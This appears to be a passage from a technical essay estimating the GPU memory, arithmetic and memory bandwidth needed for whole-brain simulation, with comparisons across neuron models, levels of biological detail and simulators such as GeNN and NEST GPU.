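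However, 100 trillion synapses among 20 billion neurons is only 5,000 per neuron, less than half the 11,250 in the tested network. At 11,250 synapses per neuron, 20 billion neurons would need 225 trillion synapses and more than twice the memory. The extrapolated network has as many neurons as the highest common estimate for the human cortex, but at most 61% of the cortex's synapses.

### Recomputing synapses instead of storing them

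Researchers can avoid using most of this memory if a random rule generates the network's connections. GeNN does this by recomputing a neuron's synapses from a random seed instead of storing them, a method called procedural connectivity. This works because a random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed.

When a neuron spikes, the GPU combines the network's seed with the neuron's number and uses the result to seed a random number generator. For each target in turn, the generator produces the target's number, then the synapse's strength and delay. The GPU adds the strength to the target's delay buffer and doesn't store the synapse. The program can randomly draw the gap between one target and the next, which avoids testing every possible target. If each connection has a 5% chance of existing, the gaps average 20 neurons.

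The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich came up with the idea in 2005, but computers were too slow for it to catch on, according to Bio-IT World's *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers* (2021). It suits GPUs because their arithmetic units spend much of a spiking simulation waiting for data from memory. Knight and Nowotny used that idle capacity to generate synapses in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity* (2020), published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2021.

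The macaque visual cortex model, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, ran on one TITAN RTX, a desktop graphics card with 24 GB of memory. That is about one byte per synapse, whereas the compact format above would need 290 GB. According to NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs*, setting up the model took six minutes. Each second of biological time then took 7.7 minutes in the model's quiet state and 8.4 minutes in its more realistic resting state, which are real-time factors of about 460 and 500. An earlier simulation on more than 1,000 supercomputer nodes took up to 50% longer.

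Recomputing synapses seems to add little computing time compared with storing them all, as NEST GPU does. NEST GPU ran the same model in the same state on 32 GPUs with a real-time factor of 15, which is 480 GPU-seconds per second of biological time. Knight and Nowotny's single card took about 500. This isn't a controlled test, because the cards and software differ and the 32 GPUs also had to exchange spikes. But the difference would probably be larger if generating synapses were much slower than reading them.

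The neurons still need memory, so "almost-unlimited size" is an exaggeration. At 2.2 kilobytes per neuron, the TITAN RTX would be full at about 11 million neurons, though shorter delay buffers would let it hold more. The 16 billion neurons of a human cortex would need 35 terabytes, or about 120 Rubin GPUs before any routing tables, which is a small fraction of the thousands needed to store the synapses. But each GPU would have to generate synapses for a share of the network more than fifty times the size of the macaque model, which already ran 500 times slower than real time on one card. With procedural connectivity, the number of GPUs therefore depends mainly on the acceptable run time.

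### Why learning synapses and scanned brains need storage

Procedural connectivity doesn't work for synapses that learn. If activity has changed a synapse's strength, the generator will still produce the original value, so the new one has to be stored in memory. Tiddia and colleagues note that GeNN supports plasticity but cannot combine it with procedural connectivity.

A simulator could in principle regenerate the targets and store only the strengths, using 4 bytes per synapse or less. At 4 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses would still take 0.4 PB. Regenerating the targets would also make it very hard to find a neuron's incoming synapses, which spike-timing-dependent plasticity has to change, because the simulator would have to regenerate the outgoing synapses of every neuron that might connect to that neuron.

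Networks that grow new synapses and remove old ones take more memory than fixed ones. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* requires that the simulator can edit the table of connections without reallocating memory, and that neighbouring threads can still read neighbouring entries. In practice, this means leaving blank entries in the table for future synapses. The framework works on a single GPU, and Golosio and colleagues leave a multi-GPU equivalent to future work.

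A statistical model can use any random network that follows its rules, so whichever one the seed produces will do. A scanned brain's wiring is one specific network out of an enormous number of possible ones, and a 64-bit seed can select only 2^64 of them, so almost certainly no seed would produce that network. An emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense therefore has to store its connections, and to form new memories, it must also store their changing strengths. Software for this is at an early stage. NEST GPU currently generates its networks from scratch before each simulation, and Golosio and colleagues list efficient loading of a complete wiring diagram from a file as future work.

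### Smaller records and slower memory

For synapses that have to stay in memory, the remaining option is to make the records smaller. The strength could be stored in fewer bytes, since a 4-byte number has about seven significant digits and no biological measurement of a synapse is that precise. Golosio and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues, *Dynamical characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution*. A one-byte strength, with 256 possible values, would save 3 bytes per synapse. It may be too coarse for plastic synapses, because learning rules often make changes smaller than one 256th of the range, and rounding would erase them.

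Simulators already choose how many bits to give each field in a record. According to *Network and simulation limits*, NEST stores the delay in 21 bits, enough for more than 200 seconds at the usual time step. Delays of up to 50 milliseconds need only 9 bits. NEST uses another 36 bits to identify a synapse's type, thread and process, and offers two ways to divide them. The standard setting allows 511 synapse types and 262,143 processes, while the setting for supercomputers allows 63 types and 1,048,575 processes.

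With careful packing, a static synapse could fit into 5 bytes, with 23 bits for the target neuron, 9 for the delay and 8 for the strength. A Rubin GPU would then hold about 58 billion synapses belonging to 5 million neurons, few enough for 23 bits to identify each one. A hundred trillion synapses would take 0.5 PB, which would fill about 1,700 Rubin GPUs, not counting routing tables. No simulator described here uses this format. GPUs read memory most efficiently in 4-byte units, and the program would have to unpack every record before using it.

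The routing tables can shrink too. Many simulators keep an index entry for every neuron in the network, even neurons with no target on the local machine. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, remove the empty entries, much as level 0 does in NEST GPU. In their tests, this cut total memory to 65% of the original, and also regenerating the synapses cut it to 22%. The remaining memory mainly holds the index, which each machine still needs to identify the arriving spikes that have local targets. Their network has no plasticity, and Knight and Nowotny's restriction to fixed, rule-based synapses also applies to it.

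Host memory is larger than GPU memory but slower. Each machine in the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used has 512 GB of ordinary memory and only 64 GB of HBM. They put the synapses, the index or both into HBM, and spike delivery was fastest with both there. NEST GPU keeps the synapses in GPU memory at all four levels and moves only the routing tables to host memory. In the Leonardo example, a GPU looks up 184,000 arriving spikes per step but reads 2 million synapses, so keeping the routing tables in slow memory slows the simulation less than keeping the synapses there would.

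### How much information the wiring contains

The memory a simulation needs is several times larger than the information in the wiring diagram, or connectome. Suppose each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons (N) connects to 10,000 others (K). The number of bits needed to specify one neuron's targets, with no assumptions about which are likely, is approximately

K × log₂(eN/K)

where e is about 2.718. This comes to 22 bits per synapse. Writing out each target's number in full would take 34 bits, but that also records the order of the list, which has no meaning. For 164 trillion synapses, the targets amount to 0.45 PB. Adding one byte each for strength and delay brings the total to about 0.8 PB, compared with 2.8 PB of working memory at 17 bytes per synapse.

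Real wiring is more predictable than this, so it contains less information. For example, if half of a neuron's synapses were onto its 100,000 nearest neighbours, the average would fall to about 14 bits per target, and storing all the targets would take 0.3 PB.

The raw scans are far larger than either figure. Zanichelli and colleagues note that imaging even a small mammalian brain at the resolution needed to see synapses can produce an exabyte (1,000 PB) of data. A mouse brain has about a trillion synapses, according to Knight and Nowotny. At 17 bytes per synapse, simulating it would take around 17 terabytes, the memory of about 60 Rubin GPUs. Most of the exabyte is images of cell interiors and membranes, which researchers no longer need for a point-neuron model once software has traced the connections.

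A compressed connectome could stay on disk between runs. But during a run, the simulator has to find the synapses of any neuron that spikes and deliver their effects, ideally within a 0.1-millisecond step. The most compact encodings slow this down because the program has to decode a list of synapses before it can use any of them, so simulators use larger records that they can read directly.

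## How many operations per second does it need, and how does biological detail change the number?

A cluster that can hold a network still has to do its arithmetic, and the amount can be estimated with a short formula. A simulator updates neurons and synapses, so:

FLOP/s = neurons × operations per update × updates per second + synapses × operations per update × updates per second

The result is the number of operations needed to simulate one second of biological time. A machine that performs that many per second could run the network in real time, provided nothing else slows it down. A machine a tenth as fast would have a real-time factor of 10.

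### Counting for a brain of point neurons

The human estimate of Zanichelli and colleagues uses 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs about ten operations per step: five for the voltage, two for the current, and a few for the threshold and the refractory countdown. At the usual 10,000 steps per second, the neurons together need 86 billion × 10 × 10,000, or 8.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

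If every synapse has its own current, the simulator updates it at each step with one multiplication for the decay and one addition for new input. At 10,000 steps per second, updating all 170 trillion synapses takes 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If the simulator instead updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, and neurons fire once per second on average, it makes 10,000 times fewer updates.

| | Every synapse at every step | Synapses only on spikes |
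|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 8.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Synapses | 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Total | 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 8.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s |

Event-driven simulation cuts the arithmetic for synapses about 10,000-fold but the total only about 380-fold, because the simulator still has to update the neurons at every step, and those updates now account for 96% of the arithmetic. At 8 spikes per second, the event-driven total rises by only about a quarter, although the simulator has to move eight times as much synapse data.

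For this kind of neuron, the event-driven method gives the same answer as the slow one, because synaptic currents that decay at the same rate can share a single variable. The method stops working if a synapse has its own property that keeps changing and affecting the neuron between spikes. Much of the biological detail that modellers might want to add involves such properties.

The event-driven total could be lower if the simulator also updated the cerebellum's granule cells only when spikes occur. Updating just the other 17 billion or so neurons at every step would take 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

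### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, sorted brain models into eleven levels of detail, adapting a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala. They gave no processing estimate for the two most abstract levels or for the most detailed, a quantum simulation. The table lists the other eight.

| Level | What the model tracks | Number of items | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Storage |
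|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^2 | 10^15 | 0.05 PB |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and changing synapses | 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8 PB |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in compartments | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10 PB |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 1,000 PB |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10,000 PB |
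| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 100,000 PB |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 1 million PB |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^11 PB |

The often-quoted range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s runs from level 3 to level 9. Between those levels, the number of items grows by eight orders of magnitude, the number of steps per second by four, and the operations per item by three, from 1 to 1,000. Level 10 is another thirteen orders of magnitude higher, mostly because molecules move so fast that the simulation would need 10^15 steps per second.

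These are order-of-magnitude figures, and the authors call them "quite debatable". In the level 4 entry, 10 operations for each of 10^15 connections, 1,000 times a second, comes to 10^19 operations per second, but the printed figure is 10^18. The estimate assumes the computer updates every synapse at every step, so an event-driven simulator would need far fewer operations. The point-neuron count above came to 8.9 × 10^15 with ten times as many steps, though it also assumed fewer, simpler synapses.

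Memory grows much more slowly than computation at first. Going from level 4 to level 5 increases memory by a quarter but multiplies computation by thousands. Beyond level 5, both grow quickly, and level 6 already needs an exabyte of working memory.

In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that a successful emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6, which together span 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two were more optimistic about abstract models, and two thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Sandberg and Bostrom used the table to calculate a date for each level. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute, where both worked, treats the required level as a random number centred on detailed electrophysiology. The lowest estimate in the table is 10^15 FLOP/s. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the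 same figure, but as probably enough to match the brain's abilities rather than to simulate it.

### The two scenarios of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues avoided most of this range by choosing two specific models. Their lower-bound scenario combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with alpha-function synapses, in which each spike causes a current that rises smoothly and then fades. Their "illustrative moderately complex" scenario uses neurons with five compartments and Hodgkin-Huxley ion channels, which reproduce the shape of a spike from the flow of sodium and potassium.

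Its synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model of short-term plasticity. Each spike uses up part of a synapse's store of resources, which then gradually recovers, so each spike in a rapid series can have less effect than the one before. In some synapses the effect grows instead.

An appendix to the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, largely drafted by the AI model Claude, quotes the figures for the more complex scenario from the 2025 report's data files.

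| Part | FLOP/s each | Number | Total FLOP/s | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-compartment neurons | 3.45 million | 86 billion | 3.0 × 10^17 | 2% |
| Tsodyks-Markram synapses | 80,000 | 170 trillion | 1.36 × 10^19 | 98% |

The products add up to 1.39 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is the total the memo quotes from the files. In the online summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues round the human requirement to about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 PB of memory. They put a mouse brain at 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, about a thousandth of the human figure or less.

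At 10,000 steps per second, 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse is only 8 operations per step. Synapses account for most of the computation because there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron and the simulator updates each one at every step. An alpha-function synapse, which has two decaying variables, needs perhaps 4 operations per step. With the same update scheme, the simpler biology of the lower-bound scenario would therefore only halve the complex scenario's total, to around 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

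With event-driven updating, the synapses need less computation than the neurons. The variables of a Tsodyks-Markram synapse decay exponentially between spikes, so a simulator can wait until the next spike arrives and then calculate the synapse's present state. This takes three exponentials at about 25 operations each, plus some bookkeeping, or about 100 operations per spike by the memo's count. At one spike per second, a synapse then needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000. All the synapses together need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the neurons still need 3.0 × 10^17.

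The total is 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 44 times less than before. By Zanichelli and colleagues' own numbers, the saving for a human brain can't exceed a factor of 47 as long as the neurons need 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s, even if the synapses need no computation. But they write that event-driven synapses cut the requirement of the complex scenario by "several orders of magnitude" for every organism.

The complex scenario needs about 35 times as much arithmetic as the point-neuron brain if synapses are event-driven, and four times as much if every synapse is updated at every step. How much biological detail increases the computation therefore depends on how the software handles synapses, and a FLOP/s figure for "a human brain" means little unless the update method is also given.

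### What compartments cost

In a real neuron, the voltage at the tip of a branch can differ a good deal from the voltage at the cell body, and a signal weakens and spreads out as it travels between them. To capture this, a compartment model gives each segment of the neuron its own voltage equation:

C dV_j/dt = g·(V_(j−1) − V_j) + g·(V_(j+1) − V_j) − I_channels + I_synapses

C is the segment's capacitance, V_j is its voltage, and g is the conductance between neighbouring segments. The first two terms on the right are the currents flowing in from the neighbours. As the segments get shorter, the equation approaches the cable equation, which also describes signals leaking out of a long telegraph cable.

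The ion channels take most of the arithmetic. In the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the sodium current is

I_Na = G·m³·h·(V − E_Na)

where G is the conductance with every sodium channel open, E_Na is the voltage at which sodium stops flowing, and m and h are gating variables between 0 and 1 that describe how far the channels have opened. Each gating variable moves towards a target value at a certain speed:

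dm/dt = (m_∞(V) − m) / τ_m(V)

The target and speed of each gating variable depend on the voltage, so the decay factor changes at every step. The program has to recalculate it with exponentials or look it up in a table, whereas a program that simulates integrate-and-fire neurons can calculate its decay factor once at the start. The basic model has three gating variables, and real neurons have many more kinds of channel.

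Solving for the voltages is also harder. Each segment's new voltage depends on those of its neighbours, so simulators usually calculate them all together to stay accurate and stable with time steps of a useful length. The standard method works inwards from the tips of the branches to the cell body and then back out. The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of segments, but each calculation needs the result of the one before it along the branch. A GPU is most efficient when it runs thousands of independent calculations, so it works on many neurons, or many separate branches, at once.

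The next table shows how much computation 86 billion neurons would need, excluding their synapses. The first three rows use ranges that Zanichelli and colleagues collected from earlier work. The fourth uses their figure for a neuron with five compartments, which comes to 69 operations per compartment per step. The last row applies the same rate to a neuron with 700 compartments, like those in the hippocampus model that Kumbhar's group ran on CoreNEURON.

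| Neuron model | FLOP per neuron per millisecond | 86 billion neurons, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4–40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich, long time steps | 10–40 | 9 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | A few hundred to over 1,000 | About 3 × 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 3,450 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 700 compartments | 480,000 | 4 × 10^19 |

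The time step affects the operation count almost as much as the neuron model does. The point-neuron count above used 100 operations per millisecond, which is above the range in the first row because it took ten steps per millisecond. An Izhikevich neuron can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond when researchers want accurate spike times.

The last row is too high for a real brain, because granule cells are small and don't need 700 compartments each. If only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex had 700 compartments each, they would take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. With about 230 compartments each, neurons would need as much arithmetic as Tsodyks-Markram synapses updated at every step. With event-driven synapses, even one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment needs more arithmetic than all of an average neuron's synapses.

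Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 also uses compartment models, but it needs 10^22 FLOP/s, more than 30,000 times as much as the five-compartment neurons. They assumed 10^15 compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron, and around 1,000 operations per compartment per step. "Electrophysiology" is therefore too vague to support a hardware estimate.

Detailed models also make event-driven synapses harder to use. In a current-based model, a spike adds a fixed amount of current to the target neuron. In a conductance-based model, which is closer to biology, the spike opens channels, and the resulting current depends on the target's voltage at each moment. *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2020) compares three published models: current-based point neurons, conductance-based point neurons and conductance-based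 branched neurons. In both conductance-based models, the simulator calculates every synapse's contribution at every step.

They found that this choice of synapse affected the demand for memory bandwidth more than the shape of the neuron did. Their analysis covers ordinary processors, and the balance may differ on GPUs, which have far more bandwidth. But the result means that detailed models normally update every synapse at every step. A simulator can avoid some of this work by adding together the conductances of synapses that share a compartment and a time course, but not if every synapse has its own time course.

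Researchers have simulated branched neurons at a large scale on ordinary processors, as in the Allen Institute's simulation of a mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, but GPU software for these neurons is newer. Zanichelli and colleagues write that GPUs and similar chips have brought significant speedups over NEURON, the long-established simulator for ordinary processors, and list Arbor and Jaxley among the frameworks that use them. Jaxley can also calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the result, so researchers can fit a model to recordings by the same method that trains AI systems. Fitting takes many runs, which the estimates in this section don't include.

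### Mimicking one neuron with a deep network

Another way to measure a neuron's complexity is to find how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate it. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict the output of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. One layer represented the neuron's branches and the other its cell body. Early studies of this kind predicted only the average firing rate.

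In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) simulated a detailed compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the cell's spikes to the millisecond from the spikes arriving at its synapses. This took a network five to eight layers deep, but one hidden layer was enough when they removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model. These receptors pass current only if the transmitter is present and the local voltage is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch strengthen one another.

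The finding is less useful for hardware estimates than it sounds, although it became popular as evidence that a single neuron is as complex as a deep network. The seven-layer version had 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. With one multiplication and one addition per parameter every millisecond, it would need about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s, nearly 40 times as much as a 700-compartment neuron by the count above. Simulating the cell's own equations would therefore take less computation than running the network that imitates it. The depth shows that this type of network is poorly suited to the task, and it does not set a minimum for the computation in a neuron.

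Parameter counts also depend on incidental choices, such as the length of the time step. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* trained a similar network with four layers, a depth at which Beniaguev's results were already close to their best. This network had 31 million parameters, mainly because it used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1.

A better design makes the network much smaller. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) presents a model neuron with slowly fading memory variables, and it matches the same cell accurately with fewer than 10,000 parameters. It would take roughly 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of what the deep network needs and a twenty-fourth of what 700 compartments need. Simulating 16 billion cortical neurons this way would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about the same as with the five-compartment neurons of the 2025 report.

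Trained networks could reduce the computation that detailed simulations need. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes networks that replace compartment models and still reproduce the amplifying effect of NMDA receptors. When two inputs arrive close together, the artificial neuron spikes much as the detailed one does. GPUs run such networks well because most of the computation is matrix multiplication.

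All these networks imitate a computer model of a neuron, so they can't be more accurate than that model, and real dendritic branches may do things the model leaves out. Some experiments reviewed in *Dendrites and Efficiency* found branches that respond most strongly to input just above their threshold and less to stronger input. A single branch can therefore detect when exactly one of two inputs is active, which was thought to require several layers of neurons.

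### What plasticity, neuromodulators and glia would add

Both scenarios of the 2025 report omit long-term plasticity. The computation it adds depends mainly on how often a synapse needs updating. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity adds little because only spikes trigger it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* assumes 100 operations per event, which adds about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 5% of the event-driven total of 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

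Other learning rules depend on the calcium concentration inside each synapse, which changes continuously. According to the memo, updating it at every step would roughly double the arithmetic per synapse in the step-by-step scheme, adding 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This alone would cancel the whole saving from event-driven updating. Updating it 100 times per second, which the memo describes as enough for slow calcium changes, would add only 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. By the memo's estimate, the memory per synapse would also double, from 16 to 32 bytes.

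Real synapses also randomly fail to pass on many spikes. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, list this randomness, learning and realistic branches as three additions that would increase the computational demands of brain-scale models. Drawing one random number per synaptic event would add only about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, assuming 170 trillion events per second and 20 operations per draw. They speculate that learning and branches will eventually make neurons take more computation than synapses, but by the counts above, neurons already do in any event-driven simulation.

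Wang and Aimone also point out that many brain disorders develop over weeks or months, so researchers would like to run models much faster than real time. Simulating a month of activity in a day multiplies every FLOP/s figure in this section by 30.

Tracking the average concentrations of neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin would take very little computing. The human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, or 1.2 billion cubes 0.1 mm on a side. Tracking ten chemicals in each cube, and updating each chemical 100 times a second at ten operations per update, would take about 10^13 FLOP/s.

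Similar reasoning applies to glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which regulate the chemicals around synapses. The brain has roughly as many glia as neurons, and their known signals mostly last for seconds. Even updating each cell 100 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update, would add less than 10^16 FLOP/s.

Those low figures hold only if averages over a region or a cell are enough. If a faithful model had to follow 100 substances in every compartment, it would be at Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6, which requires 10^25 FLOP/s. The same biological mechanism can therefore add almost no computation or make the simulation impossible, depending on the resolution.

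Gap junctions, which connect some neurons electrically, pass current all the time, so the connected neurons have to exchange voltages at every step, even when neither spikes. This adds little arithmetic, but the simulator can no longer send data between GPUs only when neurons spike.

### Why nobody knows which level is enough

A model can leave out small-scale detail if the detail affects larger scales only through averages. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and give computers as an example. A computer's logic operations don't depend on the exact currents in its transistors, so another computer can emulate it without simulating the electronics. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies keep influencing large ones. Whole brain emulation assumes that the brain has a scale, somewhere between atoms and behaviour, below which detail can be left out, but no one has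 yet located it.

People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, so the brain's moment-to-moment activity seems robust to damage. But experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions by stimulating a single neuron. Learning seems easier to disrupt. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* notes that benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, that lack of sleep disrupts their storage, and that changing one amino acid in an enzyme measurably affects cognition. The memo concludes that plasticity rules probably have to reflect molecular detail.

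That conclusion doesn't establish how much computation the rules need. At the scale of the network, a drug that acts on one type of receptor may only prolong a current or weaken a synapse. A simple model could represent that by changing one number. Researchers would need molecular experiments to find the right number, but the simulation wouldn't have to include the molecules.

The answer also depends on the purpose of the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical human from one that keeps a particular person's memories and skills. Fiala thought that capturing an individual would take at least level 4, and probably level 6 or higher to include everything that ion channels and internal chemistry contribute. Early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can safely leave out.

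Comparing a model with a real brain is also difficult. Neural activity is noisy and probably chaotic, so even a perfect model would soon differ from the original spike by spike. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting any error smaller than the brain's own variation between repeated trials. Current tests are much coarser. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced, tests how well models predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish, but its recordings sample each neuron only once per second, far too rarely to show individual spikes. Models with quite different parameters can also produce the same output, so a good score doesn't prove that the mechanism is right.

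Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building a model with as much detail as possible and then removing detail until its behaviour changes. Small animals are the obvious place to try this. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. A level 6 model of it would need about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of the computation per neuron, which is the peak speed of roughly 230 Rubin GPUs. Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986 but still have no faithful emulation of it, because they lack measurements of how its neurons and synapses behave, which a faster computer can't supply.

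## What limits the speed: arithmetic, memory bandwidth or traffic between GPUs?

A GPU cluster large enough to store a cortex can do far more arithmetic than a point-neuron simulation needs. Storing 100 trillion synapses at 25 bytes each takes 31,250 H100s, which together can perform 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s. An event-driven simulation of the whole brain needs 8.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a two-hundredth of that. If arithmetic were the only limit, the cluster would run the simulation much faster than real time. Actual simulations of large networks run slower than real time because they spend most of their time moving data within and between GPUs.

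### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Dividing a processor's peak arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth gives the intensity at which a program can use both fully. For the H100, this is 67 teraFLOP/s divided by 3.35 TB/s, or 20 operations per byte. For Rubin, it is about 7. A program with a lower intensity leaves arithmetic units idle while they wait for data from memory.

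Delivering a spike across one synapse takes a single addition, for which the GPU reads a 12-byte record, reads a 4-byte slot in the target's delay buffer and writes the slot back, moving 20 bytes in total. At that ratio of 0.05 operations per byte, an H100 using its full memory bandwidth would use 0.25% of its arithmetic capacity. Updating a neuron takes about ten operations on roughly 32 bytes, or 0.3 operations per byte, which would still use only 1.5%.

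AI models make much better use of the same hardware. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations on 3n² numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the intensity is n/3 operations per byte, or more than 1,300 for matrices with 4,096 rows. It is this high because the GPU uses each number thousands of times after fetching it, whereas a spiking simulation uses a synapse once and may not need it again for a second.

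More biological detail doesn't change the arithmetic intensity much. Cremonesi and Schürmann counted the operations and data traffic in their three published models by hand. The branched neurons need about 37,000 times as many operations as the simplest point neurons, but their intensities are similar, at 0.27 and 0.23 respectively. The conductance-based point neurons have the lowest intensity, at 0.13. Storing numbers in 4 bytes instead of 8 would roughly double these values and still leave them far below 20.

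### How much bandwidth the synapses take

The 31,250 H100s have a combined memory bandwidth of 105 PB per second, and the synapses fill 2.5 PB, so reading every synapse once takes 24 milliseconds. A simulator that did this at every 0.1-millisecond step would run about 240 times slower than real time, even without counting the time for arithmetic and sending spikes. This slowdown doesn't depend on the number of GPUs as long as their memory is full, because each one reads its own 80 GB.

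At one spike per neuron per second, an event-driven simulator reads each synapse once a second on average, which takes 2.5 PB per second, or 2.4% of peak memory bandwidth. At 8 spikes per second, this rises to 19%. Memory bandwidth would therefore allow the simulation to run at 5 to 40 times real-time speed.

This assumes that the GPU moves only the bytes it needs, but memory hardware moves data in blocks. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) assumes that an ordinary processor fetches a 64-byte block for each access during spike delivery, even when the program needs only one 8-byte number. NVIDIA's GPUs move 32-byte blocks, which wastes less bandwidth.

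The waste is small if a GPU reads a long run of neighbouring synapses, as it does when the whole network fits on one GPU. In a large random network the runs get shorter. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021), a study of NEST on ordinary processors, notes that the runs approach a length of one when the network has more neurons than a thread has synapses. With 10,000 synapses per neuron spread over 31,250 GPUs, a neuron has on average one synapse on every third GPU. The GPU then reads 32 bytes to get each 12-byte record. Updating the delay buffer takes another 32-byte read and a 32-byte write, unless the slot is already in the GPU's cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Buffers reaching 50 milliseconds ahead would take 640 MB per GPU, but the H100's main cache holds 50 MB.

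At 96 bytes per synaptic event, the cluster would need 9% of its peak bandwidth at one spike per second and 73% at eight. So memory bandwidth should still allow real-time simulation, though with little to spare at the higher rate.

Scattered access also takes time because a processor can't predict which address it will need next. A single request to a GPU's memory takes hundreds of nanoseconds, but the delays overlap because synaptic events in the same step don't depend on one another. In *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations* (2019), multiplying the number of accesses by the delay of each one predicted run times more than ten times too long. The number of requests a chip can have in progress at once matters more than the delay of each one, and GPUs can keep many in progress because they run thousands of threads.

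### Cannell's argument about separate memory

In 2011 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, argued that separating memory from arithmetic would limit a GPU simulation of a cortex to about normal human speed. If the memory and the arithmetic units are both flat grids, the amount of data that can cross between them in one clock cycle grows only with the square root of the memory's size, just as a square's edge grows with the square root of its area. Cannell estimated that a high-end GPU of the time could access about 100 bytes per cycle for every billion bytes of memory. Matching the brain's memory, which Cannell put at 100 terabytes, would take 100,000 GPUs, and together they could access 10 megabytes per cycle.

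In this account, the cortex stores and processes information in the same place, so it can compute on nearly all its memory at once. Cannell thought hardware built the same way could run about a million times faster than GPUs with the same area and power.

If a GPU reads 100 of every billion bytes of its memory in each cycle, and runs at about a billion cycles per second, it reads its whole memory about 100 times a second. This can be checked against manufacturers' figures.

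| GPU | Introduced | Memory | Bandwidth | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce GTX 580 (desktop) | 2010 | 1.5 GB | 192 GB/s | 128 |
| Tesla M2090 (data centre) | 2011 | 6 GB | 177 GB/s | 30 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 42 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 288 GB | 19,200 GB/s | 67 |

Cannell's estimate was accurate for desktop cards. The ratio of bandwidth to memory has only about halved in fifteen years, as Rubin has 100 times the bandwidth of the GTX 580 and 192 times the memory.

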